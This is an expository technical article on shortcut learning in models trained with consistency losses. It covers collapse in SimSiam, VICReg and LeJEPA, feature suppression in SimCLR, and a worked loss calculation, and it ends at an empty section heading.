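# Shortcut learning under consistency losses: how models satisfy invariance objectives by ignoring their inputs

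## What a consistency loss rewards and how ignoring the input satisfies it

Training a machine learning model means adjusting its weights step by step to reduce a number called the loss. A consistency loss, which can be the whole loss or one term of it, grows when the model gives different outputs for two versions of the same input. The two versions might be a photograph and a cropped copy of it, or a question and a rephrasing of it. The designer picks changes that should not affect the right answer, and the loss pushes the model towards outputs that stay the same under those changes.

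A model can reduce this loss by finding the part of the input that determines the answer and reading it correctly in both versions. It can also ignore the input, because an output that never changes is the same for any two versions. Both solutions score perfectly, so the score alone can't distinguish them. Much of the engineering around consistency losses aims to prevent the second.

### Terms, and why people train for consistency

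Each altered version of an input is a *view*. Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, make two views of every picture by altering it at random, and they describe *invariance* as two observations of the same concept producing the same output. Invariance is always to a particular change. A program that reads handwriting should be invariant to the colour of the ink but not to the stroke that turns a 1 into a 7. The *evidence* is the part of the input that determines the right answer, such as the height of a bar in a question about a bar chart. A *shortcut* is a rule that lowers the training loss without using this evidence.

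The oldest reason for using such losses is a shortage of labels, the correct answers that people attach to training examples by hand. A consistency loss needs only pairs of views. *Consistency Regularization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) describes the technique as common in semi-supervised learning, where only a few examples have labels. The classifier's output on an unlabelled picture must not change when the picture is altered without changing its meaning. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) write that these methods are attractive for large language models because they are simple, scale well and mostly don't need labels, but they warn that "consistency is not the same as correctness".

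Robustness is another reason to want consistency. Engineers can write a robot's commands as target positions for its joints or as offsets from their current positions, and the two notations describe the same movement. In *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written*, Karim and Chlon (2026) trained a model on one notation and had it pick the action that would reach a goal. It picked correctly 53.1% of the time in that notation and 15.4% in the other. People also want stable answers for their own sake. A radiologist may ask "Is there evidence of pneumothorax?" (air trapped around the lung), while a colleague asks "Does this show a pneumothorax?" In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) start from the requirement that a medical model answer both questions the same way.

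### The loss and everything that brings it to zero

In its general form the loss is

L = E[ d( f(t₁(x)), f(t₂(x)) ) ]

Here x is an input, t₁ and t₂ are two changes picked at random from the designer's list, and f is the model, or whichever part of it the designer wants to hold steady. The distance d is zero when the two outputs are equal and positive otherwise. E is the average over inputs and changes. Africa and Mani write the loss this way and point out that the changes, f and d together determine what kind of agreement the training enforces.

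L is an average of non-negative numbers, so it is zero only when all of them are zero. This happens exactly when f gives the same output on any two views of the same input that training can produce (ignoring pairs with zero probability). The condition doesn't involve labels or constrain how outputs on different inputs compare. A function that always answers correctly therefore has zero loss, and so does a function that returns the same output for every input.

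Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006) described this problem in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*. They trained networks to place similar images close together, and warned that minimising only the distance between similar pairs usually leads to collapse, since a constant output makes every distance zero. They compared similar images to weights joined by springs that only pull, and concluded that dissimilar images need springs that push. In *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026) prove a stronger version for a squared-error consistency term combined with a second label-free task, in which the network predicts its own internal code for an image's hidden patches from the visible ones. A constant code still makes the total loss exactly zero, because hidden patches are easy to predict when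 every patch has the same code.

An extra term therefore helps only if a constant output does badly on it. One candidate is a *task loss*, the part of the objective that rewards correct answers, usually given by labels. Another is an *anti-collapse term*, meaning anything people add to the objective or the training procedure to rule out a constant output.

Many functions between the perfect answerer and the constant also have zero loss. If f is constant across the views of each input, then so is g(f(x)) for any function g. For example, a model that names a dog's breed whatever the lighting has zero loss. So does a model that reports only "dog" or "not a dog", and so does one that reports "picture" for every input. Each of these models keeps less information than the one before, but the loss stays at zero. The consistency term alone therefore does nothing to prevent training from discarding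 all information about the input.

A bad choice of views can even force a model to discard useful information. Suppose the designer allows very tight crops, and one crop of a cow picture shows the same patch of grass as one crop of a sheep picture. A perfectly consistent model must give the grass the same output as both whole pictures, so it can no longer tell cows from sheep. Karim and Chlon prove a lower bound on the resulting error for a predictor that receives one view without knowing which. Under perfect consistency, its best possible log loss is at least as large as the best possible log loss from the least informative view alone. They rejected a pair of cameras as views for that reason. The correct outcome's average rank among the candidates was 6.6 with one camera and 23.3 with the other, and a model that had to give the same prediction from either would have had to discard what only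 the better camera shows.

Two techniques recur in the training of such models, and neither rules out the constant answer. *Stop-gradient* treats one branch's output as a fixed target, so that training changes only the other branch. This changes how the weights update but not the value of the loss, so a constant answer still scores zero. *See Less, See Right* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to pull a model's answer on a full chart towards its answer on a trimmed chart, but not the reverse. *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a large model by training small added matrices while the original weights stay frozen. Sadanandan and Behzadan's added matrices amount to about 0.1% of their medical model's parameters, yet after consistency training without labels the model still answered "Yes" to every question.

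### Shortcut learning in general

Shortcuts are older and much more widespread than consistency losses. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) groups cases from many areas of machine learning as shortcuts, which it defines as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. One image classifier recognised cows on pasture but failed on cows elsewhere, because it relied on the grass. Another detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there.

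Their toy experiment illustrates this clearly. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes switched corners, because it had learned location instead of shape. Both rules fit the training pictures, so the network could not have learned from them that shape was the intended rule.

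Consistency training has the same ambiguity. Geirhos and colleagues recommend testing on data that differ systematically from the training data, because a shortcut usually fails there, as the location rule does. But a model that always gives the same output stays perfectly consistent on any data, so detecting this shortcut requires measuring something other than consistency.

### What the model may end up ignoring

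Ignoring part of the input is often correct. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of an object recogniser, whose output should not change when the object shifts slightly to the side. The degree of damage depends on what else the model ignores.

In *total collapse* the model gives the same output for every input. A bathroom scale jammed at 70 kg gives the same reading however you stand on it, but it also gives that reading for a child or a suitcase. *VICReg* (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021) uses "collapse" more broadly, for outputs that are constant or uninformative. Collapse can also be nearly total. *Representation Learning via Consistent Assignment of Views to Clusters* (2021), which describes a method for sorting unlabelled images into groups, reports that consistency on its own sends all the images to one group "or just to a handful of them".

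*Feature suppression* means that the model keeps some features the views share and discards others that matter. A new teacher might similarly learn to recognise pupils by their coats. Two glimpses of the same child on the same morning share a face and a coat, and the coat is easier to recognise, so the teacher gets every match right without learning the faces. When the weather changes and the pupils wear different coats, the teacher can no longer recognise them. In chart questions, the easier feature may be text. Zhang and colleagues remark that a model can satisfy a consistency term by using the words around a figure, or general language patterns, without attending to the curves.

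*Excessive invariance* means that the output stays the same under a change that should alter it. For example, ignoring typing errors usually helps a reader, but someone with that habit may also miss the one-letter change from "the clinic is now open" to "the clinic is not open" and take the second sentence to mean its opposite.

Total collapse is the extreme case of both milder failures and the easiest to spot, because the outputs stop varying. The outputs can still look healthy in the milder cases. Giakoumoglou and colleagues make a related distinction for image models among a constant solution with zero loss, outputs that vary in only a few directions, and outputs that vary in many directions but carry little information about what is in the picture. They note that these can occur independently, so checking that a model's outputs vary provides only weak reassurance.

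### A worked example

A small calculation shows when a shortcut wins even though labels are present. Suppose a model answers yes/no questions about images, every question comes in two wordings, and the total loss is

total = cross-entropy + w × consistency

Cross-entropy is the task loss here: minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true answer, averaged over wordings and questions. For consistency, take the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when they are equal:

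KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) · ln( P(a) / Q(a) )

The sum runs over the possible answers a. KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) usually differ, so the example uses the mean of the two, as Sadanandan and Behzadan do. The weight w sets how much consistency counts.

Model A uses the image. For every question, it assigns the true answer a probability of 0.9 under one wording and 0.7 under the other. Its cross-entropy is the mean of −ln 0.9 = 0.105 and −ln 0.7 = 0.357, which is 0.231. The KL divergence from the first distribution to the second is 0.116, the reverse divergence is 0.154, and their mean is 0.135.

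Model B ignores the image and the question. It always outputs the base rate, so if 80% of the true answers are "yes", it gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 every time. Its cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.223 when the answer is "yes" and −ln 0.2 = 1.609 when it is "no", for an average of 0.500. No constant prediction can do better. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) states that the lowest risk a constant predictor can achieve is the entropy of the labels, for cross-entropy and any other strictly proper scoring rule (one whose expected loss is lowest only when the predicted probabilities match the true ones). Because B's output never changes, its consistency term is exactly zero.

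Model C uses the image and assigns probability 0.9 to the true answer under both wordings. Its cross-entropy is 0.105 and its consistency term is zero.

| Model | Cross-entropy | Consistency | Total, w = 1 | Total, w = 3 | Total, w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reads the image, wavers | 0.231 | 0.135 | 0.366 | 0.636 | 0.771 |
| B: base rate, 50% "yes" | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| B: base rate, 80% "yes" | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
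| B: base rate, 95% "yes" | 0.199 | 0 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.199 |
| C: reads the image, steady | 0.105 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 |

The more lopsided the labels, the smaller the weight w at which ignoring the input gives a lower total. With 80% "yes" labels, B has a lower total than A once w exceeds (0.500 − 0.231) / 0.135, or about 2.0. With balanced labels, the threshold rises to about 3.4. With 95% "yes" labels, B has the lower total at any weight, including zero, because its cross-entropy is already below A's.

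Model A chooses the true answer under both wordings of every question, because 0.9 and 0.7 are both above one half. Its *flip rate*, the share of questions whose answer changes under rewording, is therefore zero. Model B is wrong on one question in five when 80% of the labels are "yes". The loss can thus be lower for a less accurate model than for one with no flips, purely because the more accurate model's confidence changes with the wording.

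Sadanandan and Behzadan use a weight below 2. They weight their two terms equally, but they add the cross-entropies of the two wordings where the example averages them, so their setting corresponds to w = 0.5. At that weight A's total is 0.299, and B's total is lower only when more than about 91% of the labels agree.

A similar threshold exists when there are no labels and only an anti-collapse term prevents collapse. In the image-grouping method, that term penalises the model for assigning a batch of images to only a few groups. *Representation Learning via Consistent Assignment of Views to Clusters* reports that collapse returns when the term's weight is too low.

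### Which solution training reaches

Model C beats A at every weight, and it beats B unless about 98% or more of the labels agree. So although the loss permits the shortcut, in most of these settings a better solution exists. The arithmetic doesn't show which solution training reaches, and the optimiser may not find the better one.

The same gap appears in proofs about anti-collapse terms. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026), on a robot-control model, calculates the loss when the encoder, which turns images into internal codes, gives every image the same code. For a given weight on the anti-collapse term, this loss is fixed, and it grows with the weight. If some other setting of the model has a lower loss, constant encoders are not among the best solutions. A heavier weight makes this condition easier to meet. However, the proposition covers only the best solutions and does not guarantee where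 a particular training run ends up.

Model A shows that the consistency term takes no account of which answer is correct. Suppose training could move A's two probabilities separately. Gradient descent, which lowers the loss in small steps, would raise the 0.7 at any weight. If w exceeded about 0.3, it would also lower the 0.9 at first, because the consistency term pulls the two probabilities together regardless of which is nearer the right answer. Only the cross-entropy pushes both probabilities up. Moving from A to B seems much easier than moving from A to C, because the model only has to let its output settle at the base rate, whereas reaching C also requires learning to read the image equally well under both wordings.

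Geirhos and colleagues would expect training to favour the solution that is easier to reach. They compare shortcut learning to the "Principle of Least Effort" in linguistics, the tendency of speakers to minimise effort, and argue that what is easy for a network depends on its architecture, training data, loss and optimiser. The usual optimisers tend to favour simple functions, and cross-entropy encourages a network to stop learning once it has found one simple predictor that works. A constant is about as simple as a function can be, but with balanced labels it predicts so poorly that cross-entropy pushes the network away from it.

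A model can keep using its input even when the consistency loss has a heavy weight. Karim and Chlon trained a robot model to choose the correct action in both notations and added a disagreement penalty with a weight of 16. (Their penalty uses a different distance, so the 16 is not comparable with the thresholds above.) The penalty lowered the model's accuracy in the original notation from 44.3% to 41.1% and raised it in the other from 40.1% to 41.1%. Worst-case agreement between its two predictions, on a scale where 1 means identical, rose from 0.779 to 0.995. The model still used its input, but it had two advantages that many consistency-trained models lack: a task loss on every view, and two views that each contained all the evidence.

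## Paired-image networks that give every picture the same code

Image networks that learn from unlabelled photographs usually have no task loss, and a view may be a crop that misses most of the object. In the simplest designs, the loss measures only agreement between views, so total collapse is easy to observe.

### SimSiam with and without stop-gradient

Chen and He designed SimSiam to see how little such a network needs. They trained it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, without the labels. Both views of a photograph pass through the same encoder f, a standard image network (ResNet-50) with three small layers on top. Each view comes out as a code of 2,048 numbers, z₁ or z₂. A further two-layer network h, the predictor, turns z₁ into a guess at z₂, written p₁ = h(z₁). The loss compares the directions of the two vectors:

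D(p₁, z₂) = −(p₁ · z₂) / (‖p₁‖ ‖z₂‖)

This is −1 when the vectors point the same way. The full loss uses each view once as the target, with a stop-gradient on the target:

L = ½ D(p₁, stopgrad(z₂)) + ½ D(p₂, stopgrad(z₁))

Chen and He then removed the stop-gradient and changed nothing else. The loss quickly reached −1, its lowest possible value. To see whether the output had become constant, they scaled every code to length one and measured how much each of its numbers varied across images. The standard deviation was zero. With stop-gradient, it stayed near 1/√2048, or about 0.022, the value for codes scattered evenly in all directions. Finally, they froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its features, using labels. It classified 67.7% of ImageNet's test pictures correctly with stop-gradient and 0.1% without, the rate for guessing among 1,000 classes.

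The network with the perfect loss was useless, but Chen and He point out that chance-level accuracy alone would not prove collapse, because a network whose training diverges can score just as badly. When they froze the predictor at its random starting weights, accuracy was 1.5%, but the loss stayed high and the outputs had not collapsed. Some researchers had credited batch normalisation, a rescaling step inside the network, with preventing collapse. When Chen and He removed it from the added layers, accuracy dropped to 34.6%, but the outputs still did not collapse.

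### Objectives that penalise a constant code

The older remedy is to push different images apart, as Hadsell and colleagues proposed with their springs. SimCLR, a widely used method of this contrastive kind, treats the other images in the same training batch as negative examples. For image i, with codes zᵢ and zᵢ′ for its two views, a typical contrastive loss is

ℓᵢ = −ln [ exp(−‖zᵢ − zᵢ′‖²/2) / ( exp(−‖zᵢ − zᵢ′‖²/2) + Σⱼ exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²/2) ) ]

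where j runs over the other images. If every code is the same, every exponential equals 1, and the loss is ln N for a batch of N images. That is about 8.3 for a batch of 4,096, the size Chen and He used for SimCLR. A network can lower this by keeping the two views of an image close and other images further away, so the constant is no longer a minimum. The cost is that the method needs many negatives, and hence large batches or a stored bank of codes.

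VICReg, by Bardes and colleagues, drops the negatives and penalises the symptoms of collapse directly. Let Z and Z′ hold the codes of the two views for a batch of n images, with d numbers per code. The loss has three terms:

- invariance: s(Z, Z′) = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − zᵢ′‖²
- variance: v(Z) = (1/d) Σⱼ max(0, γ − √(Var(zʲ) + ε))
- covariance: c(Z) = (1/d) Σ [C(Z)]ᵢⱼ², summed over i ≠ j

total = 25 s(Z, Z′) + 25 [v(Z) + v(Z′)] + [c(Z) + c(Z′)]

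Here zʲ is the j-th number of the code across the batch, C(Z) is the covariance matrix, γ is 1 and ε is 0.0001. A constant code makes both the invariance and covariance terms zero, because its two views match and constant numbers have zero covariance. But each v is then 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, so the total is 49.5, whereas a network with matching views, enough spread and uncorrelated numbers scores zero. A network could satisfy the variance term alone by copying one varying number into every position of the code, so the covariance term penalises such copies.

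Barlow Twins, from which Bardes and colleagues took the covariance idea, combines the two requirements in one matrix. It rescales each number in the code over the batch, then correlates the numbers from one view with those from the other. Training pushes the resulting matrix towards the identity, so that each number correlates perfectly with its counterpart in the other view and not at all with the rest. A number that is the same for every image has no variation to correlate, so its diagonal entry cannot reach 1.

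In all three methods, a constant output scores worse than something else the network could produce, but training can still get stuck near collapse. Bardes and colleagues use the standard deviation in the variance term because the gradient of the variance itself would fade as the codes approached their mean. *The Standard Deviation in VICReg Buys a Safety Margin* (2026) explains that a constant code dimension scores 1 under the variance version and 1 − √ε under the standard-deviation version, so the two penalise collapse almost equally. Close to a constant, however, the chain rule gives the standard-deviation version a gradient up to 50 times as large with VICReg's ε.

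### Stop-gradient and the route training takes

Neither SimSiam nor its predecessor BYOL has a loss term that penalizes giving every image the same code. Both use a predictor and a stop-gradient, but BYOL takes its targets from a second network, whose weights are a slow moving average of the first network's. A constant code minimizes both losses, yet training usually reaches a different solution.

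The stop-gradient can't prevent collapse without the predictor. If the predictor h is removed, one half of SimSiam's loss moves z₁ towards a fixed z₂ and the other half moves z₂ towards a fixed z₁. Together, these updates equal half the update the loss would give without the stop-gradient. Chen and He ran this version and again got 0.1% accuracy. BYOL's moving average was less important. Without it, BYOL's developers first reported 0.3% accuracy, but they later reached 66.9% by raising the predictor's learning rate tenfold.

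Chen and He suggest that SimSiam alternates between two tasks. It fits the network to a fixed target code for each image, then resets each target to the network's average output over the image's views. On this account, the predictor helps because a single random view gives a poor estimate of that average. As evidence, they removed the predictor, used a running average of each image's codes as the target, and got 55.0% accuracy. They add that this doesn't explain why collapse doesn't happen, which they leave as an empirical observation.

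Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, worked out an explanation for a simplified case. Their encoder and predictor are each a single matrix with no constant offset, so collapse means that the encoder's weights W go to zero. They prove that without stop-gradient W does shrink to zero, given a mild condition, and that the same happens without the predictor. With both in place, and with some symmetry assumptions about the data and the predictor, training splits into separate equations for separate directions in the code. Let p be the predictor's strength in one direction. Once the starting conditions have faded, it changes at the rate

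dp/dt = p² [τ − (1 + σ²) p] − η p

where σ² measures how much the views of one image differ, η is the weight decay (a steady shrinking of all weights that most training includes), and τ is the size of the target network relative to the encoder, which is 1 in SimSiam. The encoder's own strength in that direction settles in proportion to p².

With σ² = 1, τ = 1 and η = 0.08, the rate is zero at p = 0, p = 0.1 and p = 0.4. If p starts below 0.1, it decays to zero and the direction is lost. If it starts above 0.1, it moves to 0.4 and the direction is kept. Collapse is still a stable resting point, so avoiding it depends on where training begins. If η is above 0.125, zero is the only resting point and every direction is lost.

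The analysis also explains why BYOL's predictor learns at a higher rate than its encoder. Without weight decay, raising the predictor's learning rate shrinks the set of starting points that lead to collapse, but the encoder barely learns if the rate is too high. Tian and colleagues tested their account by computing a linear predictor directly from the statistics of the codes instead of training it. On ImageNet, this reached 72.4% accuracy, compared with 69.9% for a trained linear predictor and 72.5% for BYOL's usual two-layer predictor. These results are good evidence that they identified what the predictor does, although their proofs cover only linear networks.

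*How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) offers a competing explanation. It splits the extra gradient that the predictor contributes into a part common to all images and a remainder. In SimSiam, the common part pushes against the average code, which keeps the codes from drifting to a single point. In a mirrored variant that does collapse, it pushes the other way. The two explanations may well be compatible, since both attribute the protection to the updates and not to the value of the loss. Changing a learning rate or the weight decay in these methods may therefore bring collapse back, and the loss will not show it.

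### Codes that vary in only a few directions

In the linear model, a network can lose some directions and keep others because each direction evolves separately. Tian and colleagues saw this when they trained BYOL on a smaller image set. Some eigenvalues of the code's correlation matrix grew while others shrank towards zero. In this *dimensional collapse*, the codes still differ from image to image but occupy only part of the space available to them, as when points in three-dimensional space all lie on one plane.

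One might expect negative examples to prevent it by pushing codes apart. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, found that they don't. They trained SimCLR on ImageNet for 100 epochs (passes through the data), collected its 128-number codes for the validation pictures and computed the covariance matrix:

C = (1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)(zᵢ − z̄)ᵀ

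The singular values of the covariance matrix C give the variance along each independent direction. When Jing and colleagues sorted and plotted them on a logarithmic scale, some dropped to nearly zero. The participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ² over the eigenvalues λ, summarizes how many directions share the variance. If 30 of 128 directions share all the variance equally, the ratio is 30. Checking the standard deviation of each number in the code, as Chen and He did, can miss that the variance is confined to fewer directions, because every number may vary substantially while many of them repeat one another.

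Jing and colleagues trace the loss to two causes. The first is strong alteration of the images. In a one-layer linear network, the weights along a direction shrink when views of the same image differ more in that direction than different images do. This is reasonable when the direction carries only noise, but the shrinkage depends on the variances, not on whether the direction is useful. The second cause occurs even with mild alterations. In a network of two or more layers, each singular value of the weights grows at a rate proportional to its own size, so values that start small stay much smaller than the rest.

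The damage from collapse depends on where in the network it happens. Most of these methods add extra layers called a projector, compute the loss on its output and discard it after training. Jing and colleagues found that the features SimCLR learned below the loss layers lost dimensions when it was trained without a projector, but not when it was trained with one. According to *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), researchers have found that measures of dimensional collapse predict fairly well how useful a network will be on later tasks.

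### LeJEPA and the shape the codes should have

VICReg specifies only the variances and covariances of the codes, and many odd distributions satisfy both. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) proposes specifying the whole distribution as an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud that is equally wide in every direction. JEPA stands for *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, LeCun's term for networks that predict the code of one view from that of another.

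They argue for this target because the codes' future use is unknown. If someone later fits a linear classifier or regression to codes with a fixed total variance, the estimation error in the fitted weights is proportional to the sum of 1/variance over the directions. Two directions with variance 1 each give a sum of 2, while variances of 1.5 and 0.5 give 2.67, and the sum grows without limit as one variance approaches zero. With regularised regression, unequal variances also make the bias worse on at least one task. These two results favour equal variances but not any particular shape of distribution. The case for a Gaussian rests on a further theorem about nearest-neighbour and kernel methods, for which it uniquely minimises the average squared bias under the paper's assumptions.

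Testing directly whether thousands of codes follow a distribution in hundreds of dimensions takes a lot of computation. LeJEPA's regulariser, SIGReg, instead projects the codes onto many random directions and compares each one-dimensional result with a standard bell curve. A cloud whose projections match in every direction must be the target Gaussian. A constant code projects to a single point in every direction, so the objective itself rules out total collapse. Balestriero and LeCun dropped the predictor, the moving-average network and the stop-gradient, and report 79% accuracy on ImageNet with a large model. They also report a rank correlation of about 85% between training loss and later accuracy. Lower loss went with higher accuracy, whereas in SimSiam a perfect loss was a sign of failure.

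SIGReg protects against dimensional collapse less well than the theory suggests. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, generated batches of 256 codes with 64 numbers each, confined them to 48 directions, and adjusted them to make SIGReg as low as possible. At the usual 5% threshold, the test accepted all of these batches as Gaussian, and their SIGReg was lower than that of all 1,000 batches of real Gaussian samples. With only 32 directions, the test still accepted 90%, because sampling noise hides the missing directions. By their formula, confining the codes to 48 directions makes the variance of the projections vary by 0.010 from one random direction to another, while the noise from a batch of 256 is about 0.008. Using more random directions doesn't help, but a batch of 1,024 reduces the noise to 0.002, and the test then rejects the 48-direction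 batches.

Das and Chaudhari built those batches to evade the test, so the batches don't show that training produces anything similar. But Das and Chaudhari also measured networks trained with LeJEPA, and the participation ratio stayed well below the number of dimensions throughout. Balestriero and LeCun recommend batches of 128 or more, and the test has the least power at the lower end of that range.

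Das and Chaudhari also dispute the target, because the guarantee for an isotropic Gaussian concerns the worst possible task, whereas real tasks have structure. In such a Gaussian, the length of a code is also independent of its direction. The view-matching term works against this, because a model can lower the term by giving short codes to images whose views disagree, which tend to be ambiguous. They therefore wrote a regulariser that keeps the even spread of directions and the distribution of lengths but lets the two depend on each other. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it reached 81.0%, against 80.0% with an added penalty for dependence and 78.9% for SIGReg. A refined version, PolarReg, reached 78.8% on full ImageNet after 400 epochs, compared with 77.0% for *VISReg* (2026), a close relative of LeJEPA. These are the developers' own comparisons, and the margins are modest. *Beyond Isotropy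 in JEPAs* (2026) similarly argues that the target may be a poor fit for data with a known structure, such as sequences or graphs, because it treats all directions as interchangeable.

Even if SIGReg worked perfectly, it would not ensure that a code carries information about its input. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) proves that, for text, the SIGReg penalty can fall to zero while the code of a context carries almost no information about the passage it should predict. SIGReg depends only on the pool of codes, so shuffling them among the inputs would not change its value. Only the view-matching term ties a code to its picture, and any feature that both views share can satisfy that term.

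## Contrastive training that keeps one easy feature and drops the rest

A network can avoid collapse by giving different images different codes and still suppress features, using one easy feature to tell the images apart and ignoring the rest. Researchers have studied this most closely in contrastive training, where the loss pushes the codes of different images apart and so already rules out a constant code.

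### InfoNCE as a multiple-choice question

Most contrastive methods use InfoNCE, a version of the contrastive loss that compares codes by the cosine of the angle between them instead of by distance. Let s⁺ be this similarity between a view x and the other view of the same image, and sᵢ⁻ the similarity between x and the i-th other image. The loss is

ℓ = −ln [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σᵢ exp(sᵢ⁻/τ) ) ]

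The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the matching view among all the candidates, so InfoNCE is the cross-entropy loss for picking out that view. The temperature τ sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. At a low temperature, the sum depends mostly on the wrong candidates that are most similar to x.

A feature helps the model match two views of an image if it is the same in both views and differs between images. The type of object in a picture often meets both conditions, but so does a watermark. The contrastive loss does not measure whether the feature will be useful for later tasks.

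### Colour in SimCLR

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced SimCLR in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* and tested many ways of altering its images. With only one kind of alteration, the network picked out the matching view almost perfectly, but its features were poor for classifying objects. Combining random crops with random colour distortion worked best.

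"A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations" conjectures that colour is the shortcut when random cropping is the only augmentation. Most crops of a picture have a similar colour distribution, and a histogram of pixel intensities can be enough to tell which picture a crop came from. Distorting the colours of each view separately makes the histogram unreliable, so the network has to use other features.

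As colour distortion rose from one-eighth to full strength, the ImageNet accuracy of a linear classifier on SimCLR's features improved from 59.6% to 63.2%. Over the same range, the accuracy of a network trained with labels fell from 77.0% to 75.7%. This indirectly supports the idea that colour distortion helps when a model can solve the training task using colour, rather than helping image networks in general.

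Chen, Kornblith and colleagues also dealt with a shortcut unrelated to the content of the images. They trained on many chips at once, with both views of an image on the same chip. Batch normalisation normally uses the statistics of one chip's images, and a network can use those statistics to match the two views without improving its features. They prevented this by computing the statistics over all the chips.

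Both fixes stop the matching views from sharing a feature. They work only if someone has noticed the feature and knows how to remove it without damaging the evidence.

### Planted digits and random bits

In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) added easy features to images and measured what happened to the others. In one experiment, they pasted a single handwritten digit image from MNIST onto each ImageNet photograph, repeating it in nine places so that different crops would share it. As they increased the number of different digit images in the training set, SimCLR's features became better for recognising digits and much worse for recognising objects. A network trained with object labels on the same pictures hardly changed.

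Another experiment put two digits on a blank canvas 112 pixels wide. One digit was always 20 pixels wide, and the other ranged from 20 to 80. After training, they tested how well a linear classifier could read the small digit from the network's features:

| Width of the other digit (pixels) | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
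| SimCLR, τ = 0.05 | 97.8% | 96.2% | 96.5% | 88.5% | 74.5% | 39.9% |
| SimCLR, τ = 0.2 | 98.7% | 98.3% | 87.5% | 24.9% | 19.8% | 20.3% |
| Untrained network | 16.5% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.9% | 16.5% |

At the higher temperature, the network learned almost nothing about the small digit when the digit beside it was three times as wide, though it still classified the larger digit with about 99% accuracy. SimCLR coped well with eight digits of equal size on one canvas, so crowding doesn't explain the failure.

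In the most extreme experiment, Chen, Luo and Li added a random number to each picture, written in binary with each bit in its own channel alongside red, green and blue. The alterations did not change these channels, so both views carried the same number. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make the network ignore the photograph completely.

A rough calculation shows why so few bits suffice. Suppose a network reads only each picture's number, and is trained with batches of 1,024 pictures and a low temperature. It can't separate pictures with the same number, so its loss is about the average of ln(1 + k), where k is how many other pictures in the batch share a given picture's number. With no bits, the loss is ln 1,024, or 6.9. With 5 bits it is 3.5, with 10 bits 0.6, and with 15 bits 0.02. In the 15-bit case, learning everything about the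 photographs could lower the loss by only another 0.02.

A larger batch makes the contrastive task harder, but each extra bit of the easy feature doubles the batch size needed to keep the task equally hard. Chen, Luo and Li estimate that 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion images. Other contrastive losses didn't help, nor did storing extra negatives from earlier batches. In preliminary runs, BYOL had the same problem, although it uses no negatives.

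The random bits did far less damage to a variational autoencoder, which has to reconstruct its input, because knowing the number doesn't help it reproduce the photograph. Chen, Luo and Li acknowledge that their datasets are not fully realistic, since real photographs don't have a number encoded in every pixel. The experiments show that a shortcut like this can satisfy the contrastive loss, but it is harder to say how often ordinary photographs contain one this effective.

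### A proof that the best possible loss allows suppression

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) prove in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* that even a network with the lowest possible InfoNCE loss can suppress a feature, so these failures need not come from unfinished training. They define a feature as suppressed if the network's codes have the same distribution whatever value the feature takes.

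A small example illustrates the idea of the proof. Each picture shows a coloured arrow pointing in a random direction, and its hue is a random position on the colour wheel, independent of the direction. A network encodes each picture as a point on a circle. One network uses the arrow's direction as that point, and another uses the hue.

With an unlimited number of negatives, InfoNCE splits into an alignment part, which is lowest when both views of a picture have the same code, and a uniformity part, which is lowest when the codes of all pictures spread evenly around the circle. Cropping or blurring changes neither the direction nor the hue in this example, so both networks have perfect alignment. Directions and hues are both evenly spread, so both networks also have perfect uniformity. Both therefore reach the lowest possible loss, even though the hue network's codes contain no information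 about where the arrows point. Robinson and colleagues prove the same result for any number of independent features and for codes on a sphere of any dimension.

The proof assumes that a single feature can fill the whole code space evenly. Ten colours cannot do this, so a network that encodes only colour could still lower its loss by learning other features. Robinson and colleagues therefore also trained 33 networks, with varying settings, on images that combine ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. The networks with lower loss were better at recognising colour and *worse* at recognising shape and texture. Seven networks trained on photographs with pasted digits showed the same pattern, with lower loss accompanying better digit reading and worse object recognition. Choosing the network with the lowest loss would therefore tend to favour one that encodes the harder features less well.

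### Harder questions and implicit feature modification

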